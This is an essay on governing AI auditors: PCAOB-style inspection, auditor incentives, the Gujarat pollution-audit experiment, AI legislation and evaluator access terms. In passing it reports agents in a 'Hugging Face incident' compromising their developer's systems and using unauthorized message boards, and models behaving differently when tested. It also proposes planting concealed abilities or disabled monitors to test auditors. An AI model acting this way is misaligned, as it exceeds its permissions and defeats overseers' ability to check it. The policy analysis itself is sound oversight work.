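Two IVOs could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because nobody has a test that can tell a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.5% risk. If both IVOs agree that the model's benefits for the coming year are worth $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the model passes when the probability of catastrophe that year is below 0.2%. An IVO that estimates 0.1% would pass the model, and one that estimates 0.5% would fail it.

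In practice the IVOs wouldn't agree about the benefits either. One might compare the new model with having no model, and the other with the developer's previous model, which already provides most of the same benefits. If the new model adds only $2 billion to what the old one provides, the highest acceptable probability falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to use. Two competent IVOs would therefore agree about easy cases, such as a model with no dangerous abilities, but could easily disagree about the potentially dangerous models the law is meant to address.

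A more basic problem with the test is that it lets greater benefits justify greater risks. The most useful models are often the most capable, so they would be allowed the most risk, and the people who might die are mostly not the ones who collect the profits. The test also compares total benefits with total expected harm, so a model with $100 billion in benefits and $50 billion in expected harm would pass even if a $1 million filter could halve the harm. British employers, by contrast, must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an auditor applying that rule would insist on the filter.

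Counting benefits has some merit, because a fixed limit on risk could block a model that would prevent more deaths than it might cause. But how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper software or better medicine is a political question, and a private firm chosen by the developer should not be the one to decide it. The Under Secretary could settle most of the question for IVOs by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. The rules could cap the probability of each kind of catastrophe, specify how to count benefits, and require any precaution whose burden is small relative to the risk it removes. IVOs would still disagree about the size of the risk, but better evidence could narrow that disagreement.

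### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed despite clean audit opinions. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that writes standards for audits of public companies, inspects the firms that do them, and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, appoints its board and approves its standards and budget.

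Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. In 2025 its inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). They choose most audits based on risk and a few at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). In each audit, they concentrate on areas where mistakes matter most, such as revenue, and give the firm their criticisms in writing.

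The firm then sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. Once the board approves the final version, the firm can ask the SEC to review the findings before the public sees them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes both procedures and notes that the law keeps these exchanges secret.

The finding that gets the most attention is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. An audit can have this deficiency even if the company's accounts are correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. This is the most important idea for an AI oversight body to borrow, because it lets an inspector criticize an audit without first proving that the developer was unsafe.

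Inspectors also examine each firm's quality control, its system for preventing bad audits. Any criticisms of this system stay private if the firm deals with them within 12 months. In September the PCAOB (2026) published criticisms of one firm from two older reports because the firm had not dealt with them in time. The board can punish serious violations by fining auditors or barring them from public-company work.

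### A falling deficiency rate and a weaker board

The table gives the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
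| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. The writer on CLS Blue Sky Blog doubts that better auditing explains all of it, because the earlier trend would have put the Big Four at 14% to 17% in 2025 and their combined rate was 8%. The writer puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement is due to chance at one in 14,000, but that calculation doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections got easier. Inspectors mostly choose audits by risk, so a change in their selection could also lower the rate. The writer suspects, but admits this is speculation, that the board removed findings after firms objected, partly because it dated the four reports over nine weeks after dating them all on one day the year before.

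Other figures don't settle the matter. Jha reports that the deficiency rate at annually inspected US firms outside the big international networks fell from 52% to 18%, which favoritism toward the Big Four can't explain. Yet Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of audit regulators around the world found problems in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, slightly more than the year before. If new technology had transformed auditing, the survey would probably show some sign of it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. Audit quality probably doesn't vary that much, so some of the movement must come from changes in how inspectors work.

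The board's weak position gives the suspicion more weight. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had protected board members from dismissal without good cause, so the SEC can now replace them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then forced out the chair, Erica Williams, and later replaced all but one of the members and cut the budget. The board's $350 million budget for 2027 still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

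The board's disciplinary actions also fell to 37 in 2025, from 51, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). More than 98% of that money came from cases finished before Williams left in July (Cornerstone Research, *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, 2026). In August 2026 the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' quality control. This has some merit because one bad quality-control system can undermine hundreds of audits, but a firm can have excellent written procedures and ignore them.

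### The KPMG leak

Inspection also fails if auditors know which audits will be inspected. KPMG had been getting poor inspection results when it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspections official, in 2015. Sweet brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and a former colleague still at the board supplied later lists. Senior KPMG partners had staff review the listed audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the scheme in early 2017, and the firm told the authorities and dismissed those involved. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found that the firm's auditors cheated on training exams.

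An AI oversight body would find it harder to keep its inspection plans secret. A frontier auditor might have only three clients and would know that inspectors would look at all three. The body could still conceal which tests or conclusions it meant to check. It could also have auditors deposit a sealed, time-stamped copy of their files on the day they sign, so that later changes would show. Inspectors' conflicts of interest would be harder to remove, because the few people able to inspect a frontier audit will often have worked for an auditor or hope to. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, and inspectors who move to or from auditors need them at least as much.

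### Did inspection improve audits?

Audits might have improved after 2002 even without inspections, because of the alarm over the Enron scandal. Researchers have therefore compared auditors who worked under similar conditions but were inspected to different degrees.

Some foreign governments forbid the PCAOB to inspect auditors on their territory, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB can inspect. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, so inspection is a plausible cause of the gap.

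DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, find that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions about its clients' controls. The comparison is fairly convincing because they account for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected every firm in a given year. They also find that the additional adverse opinions went to clients with genuine problems, which suggests that firms were not simply issuing more of them as a precaution.

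The board's oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their fiscal years and auditors. *Public Audit Oversight* uses these differences in timing to show that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun. This is evidence that investors trusted the reported numbers more, but not necessarily that the numbers were better.

According to *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, after the PCAOB inspected an auditor outside the United States and reported no deficiencies, the auditor's clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries without a regulator that inspected auditors. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* suggests that, among audit firms outside the Big Four, clients of those inspected every year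 may get better audits but also pay significantly higher fees than clients of those inspected every three years.

Together, these studies make a good case that inspection improved financial audits, though they measure quality indirectly. The most relevant result for AI may be in Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, which found that when the PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors in 2005, financial reporting also improved at those auditors' other clients, which the board had no power to examine. The auditors apparently changed how they worked for all their clients, so an AI oversight body might help even if it could inspect only a few audits in depth. But researchers won't be able to repeat these studies for frontier AI, because the studies depend on large numbers of companies and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

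### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards, inspect audits and publish analysis of the market. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases to the authorities. Governments would give final approval to its standards, but it could pay private-sector salaries, since it would compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Several governments would appoint and remove board members, and its funding would come from varied sources, to keep any one government from controlling it. A significant share of the board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

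The PCAOB's last two years support the worry about control by a single government. The SEC was able to change the board's direction without abolishing it because it already controlled the board's appointments and budget. Permission to pay private-sector salaries helps little if a government can cut the budget that funds them. An AI body would be safer if it were funded by a fee on developers, fixed by law for several years at a time.

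Having several governments appoint the board is a good idea, but a board with full powers may be unconstitutional in the United States. In the 2010 case the Supreme Court treated PCAOB members as officers of the United States, whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint. A board member chosen by Britain or Japan could probably help write standards but not punish an American auditor. It would be more realistic for a joint board to write standards and publish inspection findings, and for each country to enforce the standards at home. If one government lost interest in enforcement, the public would still see the findings. Governments that kept PCAOB inspectors out for years might well do the same to AI inspectors, and China would be the hardest case.

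The proposal should limit industry influence more strictly. "Significant representation" from outside could mean two seats of nine. Sarbanes-Oxley allows only two of the PCAOB's five members to be current or former certified public accountants, and a body overseeing AI auditors could similarly limit people from AI developers and auditors, combined, to a minority of seats. Staff might still sympathize with the auditors they inspect, but the two industries couldn't outvote everyone else.

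Standards may also arrive too late. In May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, the PCAOB adopted a new standard on audit firms' quality control. It postponed the standard and then reopened it for comment in June 2026, in its *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026). The SEC approved the changes in November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, and the standard is due to take effect on December 15, 31 months after the PCAOB adopted it. An AI standard that named particular tests would be useless after such a delay.

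Brundage and colleagues recommend stable goals and changeable practices. A standard might require auditors to find out whether a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The staff would then list the tests that are currently good enough, and the list would expire after six months. The governments would approve only the goals. This would be much faster, but it would give the staff a great deal of power, since lenient tests can defeat a demanding goal. The staff should at least publish the list and their reasons for changing it.

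Detailed standards also encourage box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a target, people try to improve the measure itself, as KPMG's partners did when they pursued a better deficiency rate without doing better audits. An AI auditor could run every approved test, document each step thoroughly, and never ask why the model behaves differently when it appears to detect that it is being tested. Inspectors should therefore ask what the auditor did beyond the required tests, even though this takes more judgment and will cause more disputes. Even the PCAOB hasn't settled what it is measuring. In 2026, one of its members asked whether it should formally define audit quality, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

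### Recognizing a bad audit before any harm

A bad financial audit often comes to light when the company corrects its accounts or goes bankrupt, but a bad AI audit might go undetected for years. Suppose that auditors have approved five developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 60%. If much better audits had reduced each developer's annual risk to 0.1%, it would be about 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the auditors had done good work.

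An oversight body has to judge the audit work itself. A good start is the standard behind the Part I.A deficiency, which is whether the auditor had enough evidence when it signed. Under that standard, an inspector could have objected if an auditor had approved Anthropic's risk report based on the staff survey alone, even if Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be safe. The inspector could also follow up on smaller failures. For example, if outsiders broke a safeguard a week after an auditor had called it strong, the inspector should find out whether the auditor had tried the same attack.

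The body could also test auditors by planting a flaw. With the developer's help, it could switch off a monitoring system or train a model to conceal an ability, then see whether the auditor noticed. The body would know what the auditor should find, which it almost never does in a real audit. The flaw would have to be confined to a copy of the system that could do no damage, and auditors who caught planted flaws might still miss kinds that nobody had thought to plant.

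In re-performance, a second team repeats all or part of the audit with the same access as the first, to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. An inspector who only reads the file can see which tests the first auditor ran and whether the conclusion follows from them, but may not see that one of the tests was broken. The second team needs a saved copy of the model with its settings, the original logs, and the developer's permission. Re-performance works best for tests and data analysis, because the team can't properly repeat interviews once employees have had time to think about their answers.

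The investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on one of the models involved to read the records, so a check by a second team would have been useful. That team could have given the same records to another company's model and compared the answers, at little extra cost. Such a check is possible only if the company preserves the records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late unless companies make records at the time of the events. Agreement between teams would still be only moderate evidence that they were right, because auditors who trained together and use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes.

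### Measures that could start sooner

A body of this kind would need legislation, probably in several countries. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality at least every quarter. The reports would assess whether each audit gave enough detail for others with similar access to repeat it. They would also apply the AEF-1 standard, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. Readers would then always learn about terms such as Anthropic's right to veto METR's review.

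Public reports can have an effect without penalties. The directors who oversee companies' auditors use PCAOB inspection reports to compare firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. In March 2026 Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), also began publishing its findings on individual firms. Reports on AI auditors would have less influence if AI companies were the main funders, so the other groups should pay for most of the work.

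Brundage and colleagues also want the reports to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Two auditors who each approved nine developers in ten at random would agree 82% of the time, so real auditors with the same approval rate who agreed 85% of the time would be doing barely better than chance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, which here gives 3 points out of 18, or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. There are too few frontier audits to calculate this from real cases, but researchers could give ten auditors the same file of evidence, with the company's name removed, and publish the range of their conclusions. This would be a cheap way to learn how much the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test depends on who applies it.

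The act provides for official re-performance of assessments. The Under Secretary could at any time order a new assessment of one of the largest developers to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, check whether the developer had made the recommended corrections, or follow up on a serious incident. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This power would let the government question a favorable assessment before anything had gone wrong.

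As drafted, though, the power has gaps. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the second assessment, so the first one could be checking its own work. The power covers IVO assessments but not the yearly compliance audits. And because the Under Secretary decides when to use it, an official could leave it unused to favor the industry or use it against a company the president disliked. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the Under Secretary to pick a fixed share of assessments at random each year, have each repeated by an IVO that has never worked for the developer, and publish whether the two assessments reached the same conclusion.

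## Independence: who pays the auditor and who controls access

Random repeat assessments would make a dishonest audit riskier, but they would not remove an auditor's reasons to be lenient. Under the usual auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. If it dislikes the report, it can hire a different auditor next time. It can also deny the auditor future access to its models, records and staff, which matters even to an auditor that charges nothing.

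### Fees and access

Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw at a developer that will switch to a rival auditor if the flaw is reported. Keeping the developer as a client is worth $20 million in future profit, and a false clean report has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed. The false report is the better business decision as long as V > q × F, where V is the future profit, q is the chance of exposure and F is the penalty. With these numbers, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the honest report the better business decision.

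Few AI auditors have $200 million, so a fine that large would bankrupt most of them before they had paid it in full. Raising the chance of exposure is more practical. If inspectors exposed half of all false reports, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough to deter auditors from filing them.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on a different penalty, the loss of the auditor's license. Suppose an auditor has three clients, each worth $20 million in future profit. If an honest report drives one client away, the auditor keeps $40 million. A false report keeps all $60 million unless it is exposed, in which case the auditor loses its license and all of that profit. The false report is therefore worth more on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. For an auditor with twenty such clients, the threshold is one in twenty. This makes a specialist with a few large clients much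 easier to pressure than a big firm with many. The example exaggerates the temptation, because real auditors also care about the truth and a developer that dropped its auditor right after a bad report would attract questions.

Dependence on access can influence auditors much as payment does, but a fine can't easily offset it. METR took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but it disclosed that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It also worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. The second concern is for the public interest, but either one leads to a gentler report on the company, even if nobody makes a threat.

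Personal ties can have the same effect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR does depend on Anthropic in this way, but the conclusion goes too far, since METR has twice published findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

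### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator.

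Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. This happened even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

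The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
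- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

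Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Backchecks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. A government that adopted only the cheapest change might therefore see little benefit.

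The experiment is a weaker guide to AI for several reasons. An engineer can check an auditor's reading of boiler smoke by measuring it again ten days later, but a judgment about catastrophic risk is harder to check. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the reports became believable. Dozens of audit firms were available, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. Most importantly, the experiment changed who controlled the fees but not who controlled the information. That is a bigger limitation for AI, because a developer decides which logs its auditor reads, while a plant can do little to hide its chimney.

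The old system's failure may be the finding that applies best to AI audits. Auditors had to be certified, could stay with a plant for only a limited time, and could lose the right to audit, yet nearly a third of audits still contained a false pass. California's register and the proposed federal license use similar tools and also let the developer choose its auditor.

### Rating agencies and competition among auditors

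Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. An analyst who doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade, AAA, could expect the bank to take it to a more lenient agency. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, points out that the agencies had government approval, as licensed AI auditors would. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that leniency made sense for the agencies because strictness would have lost them customers immediately, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten the firm.

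Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, an internal team that monitored securities judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees up front, so that a bank could no longer pay only for a grade it liked, though it could still use a different agency next time.

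Scholl expects AI auditors to behave the same way. If developers choose among competing IVOs, each will apply the minimum rules the government allows and compete on speed and price. Customers won't necessarily object, because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Buyers of a building, by contrast, want strict fire codes because they would be inside during a fire. Penalties after the fact are also often small. An accounting firm that had audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine.

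Supporters of IVOs reply that a lenient IVO could lose its license. Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-IVO nonprofit Fathom, also argues that separating technical findings from political choices would "insulate the facts". In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can impose penalties on a developer. This is an advantage because an IVO that can only refuse certification has to choose between staying silent and losing its client.

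The threat of losing a license deters bad audits only if the government notices them. Mistakes by an independent verification organization (IVO) could stay hidden even longer than the credit rating agencies' bad AAA ratings did, and the agencies issued those ratings even though they also had something to lose.

Scholl also thinks the obvious remedy, random assignment of auditors, would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs inventive, but that seems too pessimistic. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for plants, but in the second year they competed for bonuses, and Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses improved reporting. An official could similarly assign more AI audits to the IVOs whose earlier findings were best confirmed when other teams repeated their work. IVOs would then compete on accuracy, though only to the extent that repeat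 audits could measure it.

### Ways to reduce the developer's control

The simplest change is to stop the developer from paying the auditor directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but in the same announcement it agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A voluntary fund would not fully solve the problem, because a developer unhappy with a report could cut its contribution. A developer would find it harder to threaten cuts to a compulsory levy set several years ahead.

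A pool also does little if the developer still picks the auditor, so someone else should choose. An outside body could draw at random from the auditors qualified in the subject, since AI evaluators specialize in areas such as biology or hacking and a completely random draw would waste their expertise. The developer could reject an auditor only for a stated reason, such as ties to a competitor. With two or three qualified auditors, the developer could often guess which one it would get, but it couldn't reward that auditor for being lenient.

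Fee caps limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. Accounting rules in some countries restrict an audit firm, or require extra safeguards, once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equally would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, so a strict cap would exclude specialist auditors and leave the work to large firms with other revenue.

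Those large firms may also want to sell consulting to the developers they audit. The standard warning is Andersen, which did both for Enron, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now restricts what else an auditor may sell to a company it audits. A similar rule for AI would be easy for METR to follow and much harder for a firm like Accenture, whose main business is advising other companies. The rule should also cover technical help, because an evaluator that helps to build a safeguard will find it awkward to report later that the safeguard doesn't work.

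Bans on auditors owning shares impose little burden and should be universal. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want are a greater burden, because they keep scarce experts out of the field for months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its rules for evaluators. The case for compulsory rotation of auditors is weaker. Congress left it out of Sarbanes-Oxley despite support from three former heads of the SEC, a version in Gujarat didn't keep audits honest, and a new AI auditor might spend much of its first year learning how the developer's systems work.

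All of these measures address money or personal interest. For access, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor who will accept less access. Before either side knows what the auditor will find, the terms would need to fix what the auditor sees, whom it may interview, what the company may delete and how long the work lasts. A developer could still refuse to be audited, but it could no longer punish a difficult auditor by quietly reducing the scope of its next assignment.

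### What standards and laws require

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to meet the standard. In 2025 Transluce received no money from AI developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of these donations were unconditional. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

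A rule that only stopped companies from paying evaluators would not cover this money. The donors can't give Transluce orders, and its policy rules out funding with editorial control. But if much of the donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, a report that seriously hurt the company could also reduce Transluce's income. Disclosure lets readers take that into account, but it doesn't give Transluce another source of income.

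According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers in a September 2026 letter to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who reduce their conflicts of interest as well as disclosing them. They also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as its own safety staff. It would then be much harder for a company to punish one group, because the others could still describe what happened. But the letter is only a request, and companies could sign contracts on quite different terms.

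California's SB 813 puts a few of these ideas into law for designated IVOs. In GovBuddy's text, an IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from a company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This bans the most direct form of financial pressure, but it doesn't address the prospect of future business, such as the $20 million in the earlier example, which no contract would mention. The reference to market rates also offers little reassurance, because they can be too low to pay for an honest audit, as they were in Gujarat.

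SB 813 also requires the state to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. The agency will have to decide whether this applies to an evaluator who works in the developer's office, uses its computers and runs experiments on free credits. A strict reading could disqualify the evaluators with the deepest access.

The licensed accountants whom AB 1405 exempts from some of its independence rules must still follow their profession's rules, but those rules barely cover AI companies' control over models and data.

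The FRONTIER Act sets a broader test by requiring independence from the AI industry as a whole. A strict reading would exclude any organization that depends on developers' fees, which could be nearly all of them, while a looser one might forbid only common ownership.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

A developer can have a lot of control over an audit without paying anyone. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Credits are less corrupting than cash because the evaluator can spend them only on the work, but they also let the company decide how much analysis the evaluator can do.

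OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, limiting it to the period from June 26 to July 13, 2026. The inquiry did not cover the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had gone on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. According to METR, the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The investigators could therefore explain in detail how the agents had behaved but could not determine whether OpenAI had been careless.

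OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in their data, which extended their time on site from two days to six. METR praised OpenAI for doing more than the contract required, but the next evaluator can't count on the same treatment.

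These terms were already an improvement on some earlier ones. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry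 it won't be enough* (2026) confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the evidence is confidential, and the company may have had good reason to enforce its rules. Either way, other employees could become more careful because they know that the person who dealt with the evaluators lost his job over information. The three researchers said they feared the dismissals had already discouraged disagreement about safety.

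Evaluators depend on informal conversations with employees because they can request only the documents they know about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". In May, a team at OpenAI noticed the models on the open internet. An evaluator who could talk freely with that team, rather than only in approved interviews, might have heard about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face without already knowing to ask.

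A company needs to stop employees from leaking trade secrets, and it could do this by binding the evaluators to confidentiality and then letting staff speak to them freely and in private. AB 1405 bars auditors from punishing whistleblowers, but evaluators also need a rule that bars developers from punishing employees who talk to auditors in good faith.

### Embedded evaluators since October

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, ideally with the access of an employee. Amodei and Altman both promised such access in September, and Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in negotiations as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI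 said it was not seeking approval over full reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

One idea in those talks was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator dependent on a single host. Anthropic's agreement with METR has a better solution. Its embedded team works separately from METR's other staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

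Anthropic announced its terms on October 15, and OpenAI followed on November 16. The table compares them.

| Evaluator and host | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
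| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data and models within agreed topics and periods; approved staff | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove supporting evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
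| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions | Its findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Some lessons; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest. It gives six METR employees company hardware and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. In the spring Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review entirely, so METR's right to publish is a large change in half a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. Anthropic says it will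 consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. Waiting may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to make its first report agreeable to Anthropic.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

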